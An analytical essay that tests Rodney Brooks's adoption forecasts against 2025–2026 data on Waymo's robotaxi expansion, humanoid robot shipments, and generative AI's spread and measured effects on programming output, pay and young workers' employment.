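In the 1980s Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university near Munich, fitted a van with cameras and with computers that tracked the edges of its lane. In 1987 the van reached about 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway. By 1995 his team could send a Mercedes from Bavaria to Denmark on ordinary roads, though a human driver had to take over about every nine kilometres on average.

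The DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007 took place at a disused air base in California. Vehicles had six hours to cover about 60 miles of streets while obeying traffic laws and sharing the road with other robots and human-driven cars. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Google started its own project in 2009 with engineers from the competing teams, and one of its cars took Brooks onto Highway 101 in 2012. Waymo grew out of that project. In October 2020 it opened a service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat.

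That launch is the fairest starting point for the deployment scale because it was the first time any member of the public could buy a ride. By this count, research took 33 years from Dickmanns's drive, and deployment has been under way for only six.

Waymo has outlasted its main American rival, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors, which owned Cruise, suspended the service that year and disbanded it in December 2024. Zoox still covers only small areas. Brooks dismissed Tesla's service as a facade in January 2026, but it has kept expanding. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) puts Tesla's service area in Houston at about 250 square miles. Brooks's forecasts cover only the United States. In China, Baidu was already providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

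### Waymo's fleet

Waymo does not regularly publish how many cars it has in each city, but two sets of estimates show where its fleet has grown. Brooks reproduced the first set, for August 2025, from a website that drew on the company's public statements. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gives Bloomberg's figures for 1 September 2026.

| Region | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
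| San Francisco Bay Area | 800 | Over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | Over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | Over 500 |
| Austin | 100 | Over 300 |
| Atlanta | 36 | Over 200 |
| Nine newer markets | None | About 700 |
| Total | About 1,800 | At least 3,800 |

More than half of Waymo's growth came from outside its three oldest markets. Phoenix, the oldest, grew by only about a quarter. The estimates are rough, but Waymo now seems to grow mainly by expanding to new cities.

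In his August essay, Brooks wrote that Waymo had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Waymo's whole American fleet was almost exactly that size at the time, and only about 1,200 of those vehicles were in the Bay Area. Brooks probably mistook the national total for the city's, although a licence can allow more cars than a company runs. The smaller number would have supported his argument better. San Franciscans own roughly 400,000 cars, so 4,000 taxis would equal about 1% of that total, while 1,200 equal only 0.3%, and some of those work outside the city.

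Waymo's 4,000 cars make up a far smaller share nationally, about one in 65,000. This assumes a total of 260 million American cars, which is implied by Brooks's January scorecard, where he equates 0.01% of them with 26,000.

This comparison is a bit unfair to Waymo, because a taxi does more driving than a family car. Waymo's California cars each cover about 60,000 miles a year, roughly five times the American average. Waymo also competes more directly with other taxis than with family cars. The data firm YipitData estimated that in spring 2025 Waymo already took about a quarter of ride-hailing spending in the part of San Francisco it served. A service can therefore be common in one city and almost absent from the country as a whole, so "at scale" means little without a stated population.

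### Rides and empty miles

The best data on driverless car use come from California, where Waymo must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures for July to September 2026. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier.

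Herger estimates about 4 million rides a month nationally. That is probably too high, because it starts from 1.4 million a month in the Bay Area alone, and the state's figures show about that many for all of California. A safer estimate uses California's September total, which works out to about 24 rides a day for each of some 2,150 cars. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy, its 3,800 cars gave about 630,000 rides a week. The true figure could well be lower, since most of the cars outside California are in newer markets.

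Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, nearly double the figure for a year earlier. Mileage rose 18% from the previous quarter, but rides fell 3%. Hubbard points out that 47.9% of the miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1%. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a taxi has to reach its next customer. California's air regulator found that Uber and Lyft drivers covered about 39% of their miles without a passenger in 2018. Waymo's share was close to that in the spring but has since risen.

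Hubbard suggests three possible causes: Waymo may have added cars before there was demand for them, it may have been preparing new areas, or it may have distributed its cars poorly while their access to freeways was limited. The data do not show which of these applied. The first would matter most for Brooks's argument, because it would mean that even a company with plenty of cars must wait for customers. That possibility is also a good reason not to judge deployment by fleet size alone.

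### The plan for 20,000 cars

DiMauro (2026) reported in October, in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, that Waymo intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Collins (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, wrote that Waymo plans to reach 8,000 first, by the end of 2026.

Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, notes that this leaves only 14 months. If growth is steady, the time the fleet takes to double is

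14 × (ln 2 / ln 5) ≈ 6 months.

From August 2025 to October 2026, also 14 months, the fleet grew from about 1,800 to 4,000 cars, doubling in a little over a year. Waymo therefore plans to grow about twice as fast as it has been, with most of the acceleration at the start. It would have to add 4,000 cars in the last ten weeks of 2026, as many as it had put into service in its whole history. Growing from 8,000 to 20,000 over the following year would require doubling about every nine months, which is much closer to its past rate.

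Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October, after raising $16 billion from investors. The loan alone would provide more than $300,000 for each of the extra 16,000 cars.

In July, Brooks doubted that Waymo could quintuple its coverage in 2027. He was counting cities, from the ten he expected by the end of 2026 to the fifty in his 2018 forecast. Waymo grew faster than he expected and had reached fifteen by October. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) says that Waymo is preparing about a dozen more, which would bring it to about 27 American cities, as well as services abroad. The October plan doesn't contradict Brooks's doubt, because Waymo could have five times as many cars without coming near fifty cities.

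Even 20,000 driverless cars would be only about one in 13,000 American cars. But they would matter a great deal to taxi drivers in a few cities, who would notice the effect long before any national statistic changed.

### What slows the expansion

Brooks writes about remote assistance more than any other obstacle. His January scorecard describes an incident from November 2025, when a lorry was unloading outside his house on a steep, narrow street. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a pallet that stuck out behind the lorry, and each time Brooks stood in its way until it backed off. The car then waited, turned partly round, paused and drove back up the hill, and Brooks inferred that somebody had remotely instructed it to do so.

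In the same scorecard, Brooks wrote that people believed cars needed such help every few miles. The California data suggest they need it far less often. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in the quarter, or 4.9 per thousand miles, which is about one every 200 miles. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car is still moving, but it would have to miss nearly all requests for help for that belief to be right.

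The average workload is also small. There are about 73 stops an hour across the state, and if each took five minutes of staff time, six people could handle them. Remote staff need breaks and spare capacity, so the real number must be higher, but still far smaller than the number of drivers that over 2,000 taxis would need. Brooks expects human intervention to determine profits, but on these figures a company that drives nearly half its miles empty probably has more to gain from filling its cars than from reducing interventions.

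Remote assistance is a much more serious problem when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that this is safe. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a sudden rise in requests caused a backlog. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo had to suspend the service. If a quarter of those crossings had prompted a request, staff would have received about as many from one city in a day as they now receive from all of California.

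Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can make more decisions without human help. Brooks compares this to removing a safety feature from software still in testing because too few people are available to respond to it. The comparison is harsh, since a car that can recognise a power cut needs less help. But he raises a good question about what would happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail too and the police and firefighters Waymo has trained to deal with its cars would be busy elsewhere.

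Cars also need physical help. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 through an app called Honk for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open, and tow-truck drivers use the same app to find cars with worse problems. Other staff clean the cars and plug them in. A human taxi driver does most of this without extra pay. The rate of remote assistance per mile was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026. If that rate stays the same and the other work also grows with mileage, Waymo will need to recruit and train support staff as fast as it adds cars.

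The expansion has also had setbacks. On 19 May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, and it did not return them until the end of July. Rides in California fell from about 330,000 a week in April to 288,000 in July and August before they recovered. On 4 July Waymo's cars helped cause a traffic jam that lasted several hours along the north side of San Francisco, where crowds had gathered for the fireworks. Waymo's reported collisions, including minor contacts, fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, although its cars drove further.

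Permits seem to limit Waymo less than they did, at least in California, where the state approved service in 18 counties in August, including Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo has said it will open them gradually, so its permit now covers a far larger area than its taxis serve. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles in five existing markets within about a week. Tens of thousands of people had already signed up when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Brooks noted in January that none of Waymo's first ten cities regularly has heavy snow, but Denver does.

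Vehicle supply is the tightest limit on the plan. In May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars, was no longer receiving new ones from Jaguar, and planned to build 2,000 more with the manufacturer Magna in Arizona. Those 3,500 cars are fewer than the present fleet, so nearly all further growth depends on newer models, chiefly the Ojai, a van Waymo designed with the Chinese company Geely. Any factory delay or new American restrictions on Chinese vehicles would disrupt the schedule.

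These obstacles fit Brooks's claim that supply chains and support take enormous effort. But most of them become easier to overcome with money and practice, and Waymo expanded from five cities to fifteen in only ten months.

### Who buys humanoid robots

The exact number of humanoid robots shipped is unknown. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports counts of 19,100 and over 22,000 by the research firms Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint, respectively. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone had shipped more than 30,000. A third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

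TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also reports IDC's figures. The 77.9% is probably the share of robots that stayed in China, while the 95% is probably the share that Chinese companies made.

Growth has continued since then. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). For comparison, factories worldwide install more than 500,000 conventional industrial robots a year.

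The uses are more informative than the totals. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and collecting training data | Over 60% |
| Guiding visitors and shoppers | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

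Manufacturing and logistics together took about 4,000 robots. Most of the rest perform, greet people or help researchers develop better robots. In the third quarter, shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth.

Some humanoid robots work in factories. Agibot, the largest maker, has robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. In March 2026 a robot from another Chinese company, Galbot, passed an acceptance test on a line at the battery maker CATL. UBTech has raised its 2026 target for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

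In the United States, Agility Robotics has rented its Digit robots to the logistics company GXO since 2024, and said in November 2025 that the robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at one warehouse. The same month, Figure said that its robots at a BMW plant had loaded over 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. These are the companies' own figures, and the jobs are narrow and repetitive, but the deployments are enough to refute the first of twelve objections that Brooks listed in January, that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work.

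The Galbot machine at CATL has two arms and wheels, and Agibot's factory model also has wheels. Brooks forecast wheeled robots and expected people to go on calling them humanoids. The shipment figures for humanoids therefore include machines much like the ones he expects to succeed.

Humanoid robot prices have fallen to that of a car or less. The Chinese maker Unitree launched its small G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and a simpler model at $5,900 in 2025. The basic G1 has no working fingers. In October 2025 the company 1X offered its home robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. When NEO can't do a chore alone, a 1X employee can operate it remotely. This takes far more labour than Waymo's remote support, because the employee has to control the robot throughout the chore, while Waymo's staff only occasionally advise a taxi.

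The history of Brooks's own company, Rethink Robotics, shows that shipments can prove little. It sold thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had arms but no legs, and still closed. One Sawyer ran in an Oregon factory for 35,236 hours, so at least some did useful work for years. Brooks says that Rethink deployed humanoids "at scale" and that nobody else has. But he calls a few thousand driverless taxis tiny, and Agibot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in six months.

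### Hands and falls

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla are trying to teach robots manual skill with the wrong data. They film people doing tasks and train a neural network to copy the movements. Video shows where the fingers go but not what they feel, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. Brooks cites an experiment in which a woman picked up and lit a match in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see everything.

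His deeper argument is about why machine learning worked in other fields. Speech recognition relied on sound processing that engineers had developed for telephones, image recognition on networks with a layout copied from the visual cortex, and LLMs on writing, which already divides language into units. In each case, people had long known how to record the signal and play it back elsewhere. Nobody can yet do this with touch, so Brooks thinks there is no good data to learn from. He concludes that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use.

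A reader made the best objection in the comments. Many experts had argued that a machine could not master language from text alone, because words refer to things it has never experienced, and LLMs proved them wrong. Robots might likewise learn from video what touch would have taught them. The reader acknowledged that LLMs had the whole internet to learn from, whereas no comparable store of skilled hand movements exists. Other readers proposed using different sensors, and Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. His conclusion is therefore narrower than his title. If robot makers add good touch sensors, as some university laboratories are doing, much of his argument no longer applies to their robots.

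Brooks is inconsistent about speed. When a reader suggested that a robot working day and night could be useful at half human speed, Brooks replied that he was not arguing about speed. Four months later, he put "painfully slow" grasping second on his list of objections. The reader had a point, since a slow robot can pay for itself if nobody is waiting for it and it rarely needs help.

Brooks's second technical objection is that walking robots fall. They keep their balance with powerful motors and stiff legs, and when one of them trips, its legs can swing with enough force to injure anyone nearby. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size one. The small humanoids that people see at shows are much safer, and he explains why with a scaling argument. If every length grows by a factor s, mass grows by s³, so a robot twice as tall weighs eight times as much. Brooks says that it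 also needs eight times the energy, but this is too low. The energy that a falling body releases is its mass times gravity times the height it falls, so

energy ∝ s³ × s = s⁴,

which is sixteen times as much for a robot twice as tall. The correction strengthens his case. It also fits the market, where small models such as the G1 dominate in entertainment and research.

A commenter who evidently works for Agility Robotics replied that the company keeps its robots in areas that people cannot enter, a normal practice with industrial robots, and that the industry is extending its safety standards to cover humanoids. He called 24 months, or September 2027, a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave such an area in a factory or warehouse. Brooks answered, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." One unsolved problem is the emergency stop button, which cuts power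 to the motors. Cutting power stops an ordinary robot arm, but a balancing robot may fall on the person who pressed the button.

Several of Brooks's other objections were too sweeping when he made them. He wrote that humanoids could not recharge themselves or get up after a fall, but UBTech had shown a robot changing its own battery in July 2025, and Unitree's G1 and Boston Dynamics's Atlas had stood up unaided in public videos. The problems with touch and falling are more serious, because a humanoid that cannot handle unfamiliar objects or work beside people has little advantage over a cheaper machine with wheels and a gripper. Some makers share his caution. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which the chief executive of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

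### One home in ten by 2030

Brooks's favourite target is a chief executive's forecast that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. The Counterpoint forecast in 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* is for just over 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026, for all uses. If shipments then grew by a factor g each year, the total for 2027 to 2030 would be

50,000 × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴).

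Reaching 13 million would require g to be about 3.7. Every robot would also have to go to an American home and still be working in 2030.

This is not far above the current growth rate. Counterpoint expects shipments in 2026 to be 3.1 times those of 2025, and four more years at that rate would produce almost 7 million robots. But theatres, laboratories and Chinese shops would have to keep increasing their purchases at the same rate, or families would have to start buying when those customers stop, and families have hardly started. iRobot has taken more than twenty years to put 55 million cleaning robots into homes around the world, even though they cost only a few hundred dollars each and do their job.

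Brooks overstates his case when he writes that no technology has come close to spreading at the rate these companies promise. Apple released the iPad in April 2010, and by the end of 2011 one American adult in ten owned a tablet, according to the Pew Research Center. But a tablet was useful as soon as its owner switched it on, and factories already made most of its parts by the million for phones. A home humanoid costs as much as a car, can't yet be trusted near a toddler and may need a stranger to operate it. The companies' forecast is almost certainly wrong for those reasons, however fast earlier technologies spread.

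### What the early years can predict

A slow start is weak evidence of how fast a technology will spread later, because even a steep logistic curve starts slowly, as the Falcon 9's launches did. The reason for the slow start matters more. Driverless cars were delayed for most of their first three decades because engineers had not yet made them safe enough to run without a driver. Waymo has solved that problem well enough to sell rides, so the delays before 2020 are a poor guide to the years after it.

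Growth since 2020 is a better guide, though not a precise one. If Waymo kept doubling its fleet every year, the fleet would grow 650-fold to 2.6 million cars, 1% of the American total, in early 2036. If it doubled every six months, it would get there in 2031. Neither pace is likely to last that long, because Waymo would run short of customers, depots or vehicles. In California its rides have grown by about half in a year, and at that rate a 650-fold increase would take about sixteen years, until 2042. That is 22 years after 2020, close to Brooks's figure of more than twenty years for hardware, and 1% is still far from mass adoption.

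Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly, but the hardest technical problems remain unsolved, so most buyers today are people who can use a robot with clumsy hands. Growth in sales to these buyers is not evidence that factories and families will buy humanoids in large numbers. If makers solve the problems of touch and safety, sales for manual work could rise very fast from almost nothing, because the factories that build humanoids will already exist.

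## Use of generative AI and its measured effects on work and output

Generative AI has reached individuals far faster than the twenty years Brooks gives for software. More than half of working-age Americans were using it within three years of ChatGPT's release. Businesses have adopted it more slowly. About one in five American firms uses AI in any part of its work, and there are few tasks for which most workers use it. Programmers have adopted it the most. They write far more code than before but release only somewhat more software. Economists still disagree about whether AI is keeping young people out of jobs, and national productivity figures show no clear effect yet.

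### A billion users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. PPC Land's *Gemini app gained 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the two totals overlap. A monthly count is also easier to raise than a weekly one, because it includes people who visit only once a month.

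These numbers are sufficient to test Brooks's minimum. On a logistic curve, the number of users grows at the rate k(1 − S), which can never be higher than k. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by half in the year to September 2026, so

k ≥ ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4,

however many people eventually use it. A spread over twenty years needs a k of only 0.22. With a k of 0.4, adoption goes from 10% to 90% in about eleven years, and ChatGPT was growing much faster than this before October 2025. The calculation could still mislead if growth slows more sharply than a logistic curve allows, for instance because many of the remaining people are offline or uninterested. But about 6 billion people use the internet, so roughly a fifth of them already use ChatGPT in a given week, even though OpenAI doesn't offer it in China.

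Brooks's reasoning explains this speed better than his number does. He wrote that software needs little in the way of supply chains "if the machines already exist", and people already had the machines they needed to use ChatGPT. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so an old phone with a browser is enough, and the basic service is free. By contrast, IBM's first personal computer cost $1,565 in 1981, and getting online at home in the 1990s required a computer, a modem and a telephone line. A person who wants help with a letter also doesn't have to persuade colleagues to change how they work. Nearly all the causes of delay that Brooks lists are absent when an individual first tries a chatbot.

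LLMs differ in one way from the software Brooks had in mind. An extra copy of Linux costs nothing, but every chatbot answer uses computing time that somebody has to pay for. The supplier, not the customer, has to buy the hardware, which makes it easy to start using an LLM but may make heavy use expensive.

### Why surveys disagree

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They explain what generative AI is, give examples such as ChatGPT, and ask people whether they use it for their job and whether they use it outside work. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), they reported that 54.6% used it in at least one of these settings, up ten percentage points in a year. They compared this with about 20% for personal computers three years after IBM launched its PC, and about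 30% for the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

The comparison is a little unfair to older technologies, since hardly anyone had to buy a machine to try ChatGPT. It also depends on the starting dates chosen, because Apple was already selling home computers in 1977. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, a post about businesses, makes the more modest claim that people are adopting generative AI as rapidly as they adopted personal computers in the 1980s.

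Surveys of firms give much lower figures. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large national sample of businesses whether they have used AI "in the last two weeks" (wording quoted in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses had done so from December 2025 to early May 2026. A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, summarised by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter.

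In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions", according to a Federal Reserve staff note (2026). A restaurant that used a chatbot to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The rate under the old wording was about 10% in September 2025, so much of the apparent jump to 18% by the end of the year came from the new wording. But AI use was also growing. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year before the change, when the wording was constant.

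Wording also seems to explain why surveys of workers show more use of AI in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms showed the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to the main European survey, whose questions covered a broader range of uses, such as marketing.

| Group | What counts as use | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
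| Americans aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 54.6% | August 2025 |
| Workers | Generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | The same | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Labour force, based on a survey of executives | Working at a firm that has adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 |

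The weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the figures for workers and executives come from Allen's note.

Most of these results can be true together, because a small number of large firms employ a large share of workers. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 200 each. If only the large firms adopt AI, half of their staff use it, and a fifth of the workers in small firms use it without their employer's involvement, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 82% of workers are employed by a firm that has, and 44% of workers use it.

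Survey answers also depend on who responds. An executive may count a trial in one department as adoption, while the person who completes the Census form for a small business may not know whether the staff use AI on their phones. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's explanations include both problems and the possibility that people give the answer they think sounds best. The share of workers who use AI is a better measure of how many people have learned to use it, while the share of firms is closer to what Brooks means by businesses adopting software.

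Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using it to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share was slightly higher. Firms seem to have believed the early hype that Brooks describes and then corrected their expectations within about two years.

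### Widespread but shallow

The best recent data on depth of use come from two indexes based on the same survey of workers. One measures the share of workers in each occupation who use AI, and the other measures the share of workers doing each task who use AI for it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in over 80% of occupations, and for over 40% of tasks, at least 20% of workers use AI. With a threshold of 50% of workers, the figures fall to 40% of occupations and under 3% of tasks.

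Use by half the workers in two out of five occupations is high for a product less than four years old, but the task figure is more relevant to Brooks's argument. In a typical office job, many people now use AI, but for different things, and it has become the normal method for hardly any task. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked about time spent using AI and estimated that Americans used it for 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier.

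Employers have a good deal of influence on whether workers use AI. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that differences in adoption within and between countries were closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage the use of AI. In the Danish study of pay and hours discussed below, where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers in heavily affected occupations had used them at work, and 7% used them daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used them, but only 28% used them daily. Workers who are keen on AI may well choose employers who encourage it, so encouragement probably explains only part of the gap.

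### More code, slightly more software

Programming is a good place to look for deeper effects because programmers adopted AI early and their software tools record almost everything they do. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a "commit" and submits one or more commits as a "pull request", which colleagues review before adding it to the shared code. The team eventually packages the updated code as a release for users.

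He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. (The average leaves out developers who were active for fewer than three months.)

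AI may not have caused all of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Their main estimate is a 46% gain, but two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows over time.

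Developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted the tools, and their output roughly doubled only after nine months. Some of this increase may reflect better models released during the same period. The effect was much larger in code started since 2022 (44%) than in older code, where it was 12% and not statistically significant. Older businesses tend to have a lot of old code, so this supports Brooks's view that new tools are hard to fit into existing systems.

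Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request nearly doubled in size. The harder question is what happened to quality. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company mostly turned to automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
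|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that sudden failures did not become more common, but the measure doesn't capture security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, so most other companies should not expect a doubling in ten months.

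Pull requests are still far from finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store their code. They compared people who had just adopted an AI tool with similarly active people in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. Their results combine the effects of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

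| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits therefore came with only 30% more releases. The two studies agree reasonably well, because He and colleagues found their doubling at the pull-request stage and did not measure how much new software reached customers.

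Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, meaning stages that still depend on people. They estimate that AI's output and human effort have an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with a single stage and equal weights, finished output Y depends on AI-assisted code A and human effort H as follows, with each set to 1 before AI:

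Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y only to 2^(1/3), or 1.26. With A at 2.8, Y reaches 1.80 if the team also becomes 50% faster at reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model has several stages in a row. Still, the example shows why a modest improvement in the human work could now add much more than a better coding model.

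Demand may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps increased in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The marketplace data also leaves out software that companies write for themselves. This is a serious omission because a bank's internal program can save a lot of money without appearing in an app store.

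These results fit the deployment scale well in one way, because producing more of something did not make customers use more of it. They also show that a willing company can reorganise an important part of its work in less than a year, so Brooks's twenty years must come mainly from companies that wait to do so.

### Pay, hours and young workers

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for effects of chatbots on pay and hours in Denmark. They surveyed workers in eleven occupations that AI should affect early, such as software developers, journalists, accountants and office clerks. The late-2024 round had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of their earnings and hours, so the results do not depend on workers' memories or guesses about their pay.

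Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how earnings and hours changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the average difference was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was also true of daily users and of people who said AI saved them a lot of time.

In workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise average earnings.

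The American evidence is newer and more worrying. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and run to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks an LLM could help with, and divided them into five groups. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since

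0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firms dismissing more of them.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. The data do not show AI eliminating office work in general, whatever is happening to new graduates.

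Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference between occupations started before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than ADP's records. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. An ordinary slump in hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

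The Danish study allows a more direct check, because it identifies which employers adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in employment of young people in exposed occupations, but the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms need fewer juniors once they introduce AI. It doesn't rule out an effect on all firms. For example, an employer that hasn't adopted AI may delay hiring because it expects to adopt it soon, and a firm that loses customers to a competitor with AI may also cut back.

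The Danish results also end eighteen months before the American data, in December 2024, when most people were using chatbots and few were using agents. AI may have had little effect on young workers at first and a larger one since, which an updated Danish study could test. For now, the evidence for a decline in entry-level hiring is good, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is only suggestive.

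### National productivity

US output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are erratic, and the preliminary estimate for the previous quarter was 1.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Changes over a full year are more reliable, and the latest is in the title of the bureau's later summary, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

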